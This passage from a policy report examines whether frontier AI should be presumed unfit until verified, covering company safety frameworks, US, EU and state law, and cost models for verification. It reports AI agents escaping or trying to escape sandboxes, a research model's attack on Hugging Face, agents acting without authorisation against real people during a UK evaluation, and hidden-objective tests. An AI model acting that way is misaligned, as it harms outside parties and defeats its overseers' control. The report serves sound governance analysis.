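These claims could serve as the upper levels of a safety case. The assessors will have access to training data, monitoring records and unreleased models that outsiders rarely see. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

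Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI instead grants access according to what each assessment needs. That is still much more access than the fourth team had in Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, where the team could only question the model. The assessors also have no veto, so they cannot stop the run even if they reveal a weak safety case.

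### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind require

Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards when it adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned improvements, and on published Risk Reports.

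The change is large, but the old promise also had an exception. The 2025 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent protections and thereby put the world at serious risk, provided that Anthropic publicly acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate. The new condition is easier to satisfy, because a company in a close race rarely has a significant lead over its rivals. Publishing a report on a risk also does not oblige anyone to reduce that risk.

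Anthropic can still choose to wait, as it did in the autumn of 2026, when it delayed initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. It told reporters that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Such a delay depends on what the company's leaders think at the time, whereas a commitment would bind them even when waiting was expensive.

Google DeepMind comes closest to requiring a safety case by name. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, evaluators look for early signs that a model is approaching a "critical capability level". If a model reaches one, a corporate governance body must judge the safety case adequate before general release. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The reviews require the company to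 show that its safeguards are adequate, but only after it has decided that the model reached the level.

| Policy | What must be shown | Stage | Who decides | Who checks | What allows an exception or a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Before release at High; also during development at Critical | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal panel | A board committee; outsiders if OpenAI sees a need | Another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards |
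| OpenAI's training guidelines (September 2026) | A safety case for alignment, containment and monitoring | Before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Senior managers, each with a veto | Four outside assessors, in a pilot | OpenAI expects to revise the guidelines |
| Anthropic's policy (2025) | The model is clearly below the threshold, or the stronger safeguards are in place | Before release | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer | Outside experts give feedback | Another developer crosses the threshold without equivalent safeguards |
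| Anthropic's version 3 (2026) | The company's assessment of risk, in Risk Reports | At regular intervals | Anthropic's leaders | Embedded outside evaluators, pledged in September | Anthropic lacks a significant lead |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | An adequate safety case for each critical level reached | Before general release, and before some internal deployment | A corporate governance body | Mainly the company; outside groups test some models | The company notes that its measures lose value if others do not adopt them |

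In every row, the company that wants to train or release the model also decides whether the evidence is good enough. Most of the exceptions concern competitors, and OpenAI's is the narrowest of those. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms what the other developer has done, judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announces the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's. Even so, if several companies adopted such a rule, each could cite another's lowered safeguards to justify lowering its own.

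### A proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and that each demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building a model that crosses the next one. The companies could also agree on a limit to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and raise it as safeguards improve. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argues that common standards would let a developer take precautions without falling behind its rivals.

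To place the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N tokens that actually come next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. A lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. Developers can calculate it early in training, and it does not depend on whether the model refuses or underperforms on a test of its dangerous abilities.

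Comparing the figures between companies is difficult, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose that two models each give a paragraph a total probability of one in a trillion, but the first divides it into 20 tokens and the second into 25:

First model: (10⁻¹²)^(−1/20) = 3.98

Second model: (10⁻¹²)^(−1/25) = 3.02

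The second model looks much better even though both predicted the paragraph equally well. The companies could correct for this by measuring probability per character and using the same texts. A harder problem is that perplexity does not capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code that outsiders cannot check.

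This rule is closer to a presumption of unfitness than any other that developers have suggested for themselves. The developer would bear the burden of proof and could not take the next step until it had met that burden. But OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play. It plans to work on voluntary standards with other developers, with or without government support, and a developer that fell short of a voluntary standard could still continue training.

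## What do laws and government rules require before AI is used?

Developers can change the rules they set for themselves, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Laws are harder to change, and they can let someone other than the developer judge the evidence. Laws and government rules on AI either forbid a use until someone shows that it meets a standard, allow it if the developer documents how it manages the risks, or allow it until someone shows harm. Governments have mostly applied the strictest approach to particular uses of AI, such as deciding who receives a benefit, but for frontier models they have mostly asked for documentation.

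### Federal agencies in the United States

The closest existing rule to a presumption of unfitness applies to US federal agencies. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-24-10, which required agencies to stop using any AI that affected people's safety or rights if it did not meet a set of minimum practices by 1 December 2024. The Trump administration replaced the memo with M-25-21 in April 2025 but kept this rule. The new memo combined safety-affecting and rights-affecting AI into one category, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies until April 2026 to comply.

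AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including control of safety-critical functions in dams and power grids, medical diagnosis, and decisions about government benefits. An agency that disagrees in a particular case has to document why. Before and during a high-impact use, the agency must:

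- test the system in a way that reflects how it will be used, and plan for the risks
- assess its likely effects, have someone who did not develop it review that assessment, and have an official accept the remaining risk
- monitor it for poor performance and harm
- train the people who operate it, and keep a human able to intervene
- give people affected by a decision a way to appeal
- consult users and the public.

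Agencies often buy AI from vendors that won't share the model or its code. The memo still requires agencies to test these systems another way, such as by sending them queries and checking the answers.

The memo classifies AI by what it is used for. If a federal agency used the coding agent to tidy up its website, the rule would probably not apply, because no decision about rights or safety would depend on the output. If the agent were changing the software that opens a dam's gates, the agency would have to presume that the use was high-impact. But an agent whose sandbox didn't fully contain it could reach the dam from the website project, even though nobody had classed its work as high-impact.

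The practices have two exceptions. A small, time-limited pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves and tracks it. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system by determining in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Unlike the entries on an airline's minimum equipment list, a waiver doesn't expire after a fixed number of days.

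The weak point is that the chief AI officer, who grants the waivers, is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. The 2024 memo also allowed deadline extensions of up to a year, and the 2025 memo set a new deadline 16 months after the original. By comparison, the operator of an American reactor with a broken generator has 72 hours to fix it. But the AI systems were already in use when OMB wrote the rule, so enforcing a strict deadline could have meant switching off services that people relied on.

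### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends a similar default to private companies. Before a provider can put a "high-risk" system on the market, it must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and appliances, and in most cases registers the system in a public database. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

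The Act requires proof that two groups of high-risk systems meet its rules before they are used. The first is AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. These systems go through the product's existing procedure, often with an outside inspection body. The second is AI for a list of uses, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and the safe operation of water and electricity supplies. For almost all the listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the company that wants to sell the system decides whether the proof is adequate. The main exception is biometric identification, where the provider needs an outside body unless it has followed the relevant standards.

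#### The presumption of conformity

The Act also contains a presumption that favours the provider. European standards bodies are writing "harmonised standards" that turn the Act's broad requirements into technical ones. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements the standard covers. An authority that thinks the system falls short then has to show why.

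This presumption works much like DO-178C in aviation, where following an accepted standard is the normal way to show compliance. Providers don't each have to argue from first principles, and the standard of proof is settled before the product is finished, which nobody did at Darlington. But the presumption is only as good as the standard. If the standard for accuracy mostly required a well-documented testing process, a provider could earn the presumption by thoroughly documenting unrepresentative tests. The Act partly guards against this by letting authorities act against a system that complies with the rules but still presents a risk.

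#### The delay

The standards were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the duties that depended on them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

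Under a strict presumption of unfitness, nobody could have sold an AI system until there was an agreed way to prove it safe. The EU instead let providers keep selling systems without that proof. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are also exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers of systems for public authorities must eventually comply. An untested hiring tool sold in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years, while an identical one launched a month later would need a conformity assessment.

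The coding agent is not on the Act's high-risk list unless somebody uses it as a safety component in, for example, a power network. The list is meant to address harm to people subject to an AI system's decisions, so a general ability to break into computers doesn't make a system high-risk in this sense. A separate chapter of the Act deals with that danger.

### General-purpose models in the European Union

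The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission and may try to rebut the presumption. Unless the rebuttal succeeds, the developer must evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.

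The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, explains how a developer can meet them. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way. Its safety chapter asks the developer to do the following before release:

1. Identify the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.
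2. Analyse each risk, using evaluations that try to bring out the model's full abilities.
3. Compare the result with risk tiers that the developer defined in advance, leaving a safety margin for errors in the evaluation.
4. Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, and otherwise add safeguards or hold the model back.
5. Bring in independent evaluators, unless none are suitable or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.
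6. Send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that sets out the evidence and the reasons for releasing the model.

The fourth step amounts to a presumption of unfitness, and the Model Report resembles a safety case. But the developer defines the tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it, so officials may still be reviewing it when the model goes on sale. The Commission can later restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

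Developers have adapted their documents to fit these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a "systemic risk acceptance determination", risk tiers for the same four dangers, and a section on model reporting. METR (2025) published an example framework for companies to copy, based mainly on the Code and partly on Californian law. METR said it did not believe that this framework reduced risks to acceptable levels, which suggests that people who know these rules well see a gap between following them and having adequate safeguards. This does not prove that a compliant company would be unsafe, because METR also warned that the example might not comply fully with the rules.

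The Act also generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face, so the Act probably would not have covered that model.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law aimed at frontier models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular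 summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

A developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing, accurately, that no outsider had tested its model. The law is stricter about promises, because a developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million, though a company at the revenue threshold takes in that much in about 18 hours. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from loosening its pledge.

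Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this design in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argue that rules made too early may entrench bad practices, while rules made too late may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies choose their methods, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it, so later laws can be based on better information. They consider the law only a first step, and want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to get fuller information about serious incidents.

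New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's SB 53. The final law gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, a shorter deadline than SB 53's, and sets up a state office to oversee them. Illinois' SB 315 follows the same approach, and Singer and colleagues trace both laws to California's.

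None of these laws lets an authority block a model for having unverified safeguards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, so a state can punish a company for having no framework but not for having a weak one.

#### California's next step

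In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. In November, a panel of four experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state, rather than the companies, would set the standards.

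California officials would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). With this power alone, officials would still presume a system fit until something happened. Compulsory testing would change that default if developers could not release a model until it passed. The panel also wants developers to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down, which would verify a safeguard before anyone relies on it.

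To protect the auditors' independence, the panel recommended that the state license them and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories because they want to be invited back.

For now, much of the legal enforcement in California happens after harm has occurred. In the same week as the panel's report, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A lawsuit can compensate victims and make other developers more careful, but it can't begin until somebody has been harmed.

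### American review before release

No US statute requires government approval of a frontier model, yet the government delayed several in 2026. In June, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that over the next eight weeks, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks.

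The White House decided to keep the framework secret and had still not published it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders could not be sure which models the framework covered. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the arrangement amounts to licensing without authority from Congress.

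Compared with British nuclear law, this review has only some features of a presumption. The developer waits while somebody judges the model, but it cannot find out what evidence would be sufficient, so it has no reliable way to overcome the default. De Mooy accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable, and suggests publishing the thresholds that trigger them while keeping the tests secret. Export controls on encryption have long worked this way, with public limits on key length.

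The government has been less demanding about sandboxes. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The practices are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. One is to confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work. OpenAI had restarted its evaluations in July without adequately confirming containment.

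| Rule | Default | Who judges the evidence | Can an authority stop the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-21 | No high-impact use without minimum practices | The agency | The agency must stop a use that does not comply |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No sale without a conformity assessment, from December 2027 | Usually the provider | Yes, if the system breaks the rules or presents a risk |
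| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Release with evaluations and documentation | The developer, with later review by the AI Office | Yes, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Release with published documents | The developer | Not for lack of verification |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government access before release | A group led by the National Security Agency | In practice, through export controls and requests |

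### Who wants a power to say no

The British government has chosen not to seek a legal requirement. On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out a plan to develop practices with companies that could later inform formal standards, but the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It tests models before release under voluntary agreements, so developers can withhold access. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Anthropic gave nobody outside the US access to its Mythos 5.1 model, and that the White House had reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them.

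Government testers also need to verify that their own test environments are secure, and a law that made government testing compulsory would have to cover this. In 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute has since changed the security of its test environment and says more work remains.

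OpenAI has moved away from supporting approval before release. In 2023 it advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposes compulsory evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. But a passage quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* says CAISI's role would be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". In September, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory national rules and for requiring developers to demonstrate that they have effective safeguards against misbehaving models. OpenAI would thus accept a duty to produce evidence, but so far it has not accepted a government power to block deployment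 if the evidence is poor.

Anthropic would accept a narrow government veto over AI models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary of a private draft. The government could halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term threat of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

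Under that draft, the government would have to make the case against the model. In the earlier example, a model that passed an evaluation of doubtful sensitivity still had a 5.8% chance of being dangerous. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's "cannot rule out" rule, that much doubt could require stronger safeguards, but a judge might well find no foreseeable, near-term risk.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined broader legislation on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026) reports that his proposal would require companies to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before proceeding. It would also include independent testing and give the government authority to block unsafe models. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further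 and permanently ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

#### A standards body run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). SAFA would turn the companies' safety promises into practical benchmarks, support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The founders had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself.

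The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American self-regulator for brokers and investment firms. Brokers who deal with the public must generally belong to that body, and a government agency supervises it. SAFA as planned has neither compulsory membership nor government supervision. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a report from a Chinese financial news site. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should answer for its own products. A common standard could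 still help by giving auditors something to measure against, and a later law could make it compulsory.

#### Government hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in the US in November, is the proposal modeled most directly on nuclear practice. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would define AI hazard levels and the safeguards each requires, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities and health officials do for biosafety. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal inspectors do at nuclear plants and large banks, and companies that hid known risks would face legal consequences.

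This would take the choice of threshold away from the developer, which no current American law does. But six months is very little time. Engineers classify nuclear facilities largely by the amount of dangerous material they contain, which can be measured, while an AI model's hazard level would depend on evaluations that may miss what the model can do. The effect would also depend on whether a dissatisfied examiner could delay a release.

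Congress has several related bills. One that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would allow deployment only if developers comply with a federal evaluation programme, with steep daily fines for violations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license independent verifiers, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. After the November elections, Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to avoid being blocked. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members.

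## Should AI systems be presumed unfit until verified?

Most current laws let a developer release a frontier model before anyone else has judged its safeguards adequate. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, thinks the industry now needs much stricter habits. In three and a half years at the company, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He gave his reasons for leaving on 3 October in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

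Robinson complains that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens its safeguards when problems appear. He writes that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where one person's mistake does not lead to disaster. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* gives the two changes he considers urgent. Companies should rely more on the safety expertise of other fields, and before they build significantly more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models "make safe choices when we aren't looking".

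The essay is about culture, not rules, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out, although the headline of Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* presents it as a call for regulation. Robinson went further a week later, saying in an interview transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that government could make redundancy of this kind "an expectation".

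Redundancy is different from a presumption of unfitness, since a company could install three safeguards and test none of them. Robinson's second change is closer to such a presumption, because developers would have to wait for evidence before taking the next step.

In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues argue that AI systems should be presumed unfit until verified. They want regulators to choose categories of risk and set a limit for each, and developers to show that they stay below it. Their example limits are a one in 100,000 chance for biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and a one in 1,000 chance for an economic shock. They do not say whether these limits apply per year, per model or over a company's lifetime. A regulator would have to settle this before developers could comply.

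### Why the burden might belong on the developer

Trial and error works when people can repair the damage and learn from it. It works less well when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies, and it would not work at all after a permanent loss of control. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, prefers to rely on existing law. Tom's Hardware reports that he told an interviewer that unsafe laboratories should be shut down and that companies could face civil and criminal liability for rogue agents. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts act after the harm and cannot collect more than a company owns.

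The developer also holds most of the evidence. It has the training data, the logs and the unpublished results, while an outsider often has only the finished product. In Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment, the team that failed was the one with only an outsider's level of access. If outsiders must prove danger, a developer in a hurry can benefit from skipping tests that might delay a launch. Requiring the developer to prove safety removes that advantage.

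Finally, the absence of known problems is weak evidence that a system is safe. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the shuttle's booster seals on earlier flights. Feynman argued that surviving those flights was no guarantee for the next one unless engineers completely understood the danger. OpenAI's sandboxes similarly seemed adequate until a more persistent model came along.

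These arguments apply to some AI systems much more than to others. The developer of a film-recommendation program also knows more about it than outsiders do, but its mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct, so there is little reason to delay its use until it has been verified.

### When verifying first pays

A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose that a system has a serious defect with probability p, and that the defect will cause a loss L if nobody finds it before use. If the defect exists, verification finds it with probability d, and the developer then fixes it. Verification costs C, which includes the benefits that people lose during the delay. The expected costs are:

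Use the system at once: p × L

Verify first: C + p × (1 − d) × L

Verifying first is cheaper when:

p × d × L > C

The table applies this to the company's coding agent and to a new frontier model. All the numbers are invented.

| | Coding agent | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of verification and delay (C) | $300,000 | $5 billion |
| Loss if the defect goes unnoticed (L) | $20 million | $10 trillion |
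| Chance that verification finds it (d) | 60% | 20% |
| Expected saving if p is 0.1% | $12,000 | $2 billion |
| Expected saving if p is 1% | $120,000 | $20 billion |
| Expected saving if p is 10% | $1.2 million | $200 billion |
| Verifying pays if p is above | 2.5% | 0.25% |

Nobody knows p in either case. If it is 1% in both, the company should start using the agent and the frontier developer should wait. If it is 10%, both should wait, and if it is 0.1%, neither should wait.

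The company can at least make an informed guess. OpenAI's red team found weaknesses in nearly every service that still connected its research systems to the internet, which suggests that an untested sandbox is more than 2.5% likely to have a serious hole. However, a hole does no harm unless the agent uses it. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. If the company's agent tried as often, the chance of at least one attempt in 200 tasks would be:

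1 − 0.985²⁰⁰ = 95%

Ordinary office work may give an agent less reason to escape than those tests did, and most attempts might fail. Still, the company would probably be wise to test the sandbox first.

The frontier developer has no such record, because no model has caused a $10 trillion disaster. Wasil and colleagues cite Dario Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10–25% chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe. That estimate is a personal judgement about AI as a whole and doesn't give the chance that a particular model has a fatal defect.

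When p is uncertain, the developer should use its average. A developer who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should act as if it were about 5% and wait, even though the lower estimate is far below the break-even point. The higher estimate accounts for nearly all of the average. This is reasonable up to a point, but a critic could defend almost any delay by imagining a large enough loss. In practice, a presumption of unfitness requires the developer to assume a high p until it has evidence for a lower one.

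The answer also depends on the test. Suppose an engineer spends an hour trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, which costs $200 and finds one in five serious holes. The test pays for itself if p is above 200 / (0.2 × 20,000,000), or 0.005%. A rule requiring such checks before use is therefore easy to defend even if people don't agree on p. The disagreement is about verification that takes months.

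### Whether the rule amounts to a ban

Critics object that nobody can prove a language model safe, so a rule that demands proof would ban them all. *Affirmative safety* partly supports this objection. In 2024 it found no research on the inner workings of models that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, few formal guarantees for frontier systems, and no way to ensure that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately. Its limit of one in 100,000 is also far beyond what testing can show. By the formula for failure-free tests, a developer would need about 300,000 trials for 95% confidence, each representing the whole deployment of a model.

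The usual reply is that regulators of dangerous technology do not require proof of safety. British nuclear operators must reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, and American operators must provide reasonable assurance. The evidence required can also depend on the use. A company that lets an agent read one repository, on a machine that holds nothing of value, would need to show very little. The rule would restrict and somewhat delay most AI systems rather than ban them.

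The reply is less convincing for the most capable models. If a regulator adopted the limit of one in 100,000 for loss of control, no developer could currently show that such a model meets the limit, so work on these models would have to stop until the science improved. Some supporters would welcome that. Robinson wants the new science to come first, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments may eventually need to confine the most powerful models to designs with mathematical guarantees, if a practical design is developed. Supporters are therefore proposing a pause of unknown length for these models, and they should defend the proposal on those terms.

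A regulator would also have to decide what evidence is adequate. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus and say many AI safety practices depart from established risk management. At Darlington, the regulator and the utility took six years to agree on a method for inspecting 20,000 lines of code. If a government presumed frontier AI unfit before settling the standard of evidence, it could expect a similar dispute about a far more complicated product.

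### The cost of delay

The history of drug approval gives both sides good examples. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, began refusing to approve thalidomide because she thought the applicant's evidence of safety was inadequate. At first she had no evidence that it harmed unborn children. If she had needed such evidence to refuse, many Americans would have taken the drug, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries.

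Congress tightened the rules in 1962 and also required proof that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had since fallen by more than half, and that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding bad ones. Other researchers have disputed how much of the fall the law caused.

Critics of nuclear regulation make a similar argument. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. If slow licensing kept utilities burning coal, the delay caused some of the deaths from coal smoke.

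The cost model can include such losses if both sides of the comparison use the same unit. Suppose a new model would help researchers find treatments that save 1,000 people a week, so that 13,000 people would die because of a 13-week delay. Suppose also that a defect would kill ten million people and that verification has a 20% chance of finding it. Waiting then saves lives on average if p is above 13,000 / (0.2 × 10,000,000), or 0.65%. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate that counting lives lost to delay raises the p needed to justify waiting and does not settle whether to wait.

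However, a regulator may not weigh the two sides fairly. The public blames it for approving a dangerous drug, but patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that the drug existed. Over-caution in aviation is less controversial because it mostly costs money. Delaying AI that speeds up medical research would be more like delaying a drug, so a regulator with the power to block such AI should probably face deadlines and have to publish its estimate of the harm caused by the delay.

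### Rivals that do not wait

A developer who waits may simply let a less careful rival release the same thing first. In the model, the loss that verification avoids then shrinks. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival will cause the same catastrophe anyway. If p is 1%, the expected saving from verifying the frontier model falls from $20 billion to:

$20 billion × (1 − 0.8) = $4 billion

That is less than the $5 billion cost of waiting, so the developer should now go ahead. Every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, none of them will verify anything. This is a good argument against relying on individual restraint, and it also supports a rule that binds every developer. A national law would bind domestic rivals, but foreign rivals would be bound only if their own governments adopted similar rules.

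The objection doesn't apply to the company with the coding agent. If a competitor's unverified agent deletes the competitor's database, the company's own database is no less valuable. The company might lose some business while it waits, but C already includes that loss.

The nuclear industry found a partial solution after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. David Victor, a professor of public policy, explains in KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that operators realised they were "hostages of each other", since an accident at one plant could destroy public confidence in all of them. They therefore set up peer inspections, which were initially informal and non-binding.

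AI developers also share a reputation, as the reaction to the Hugging Face attack showed. But American electricity companies in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, which gained little when a plant in another state fell behind schedule. An AI developer can take a delayed rival's customers within weeks, so it has a stronger reason to cut corners or leave the arrangement.

### Who verifies the verifier

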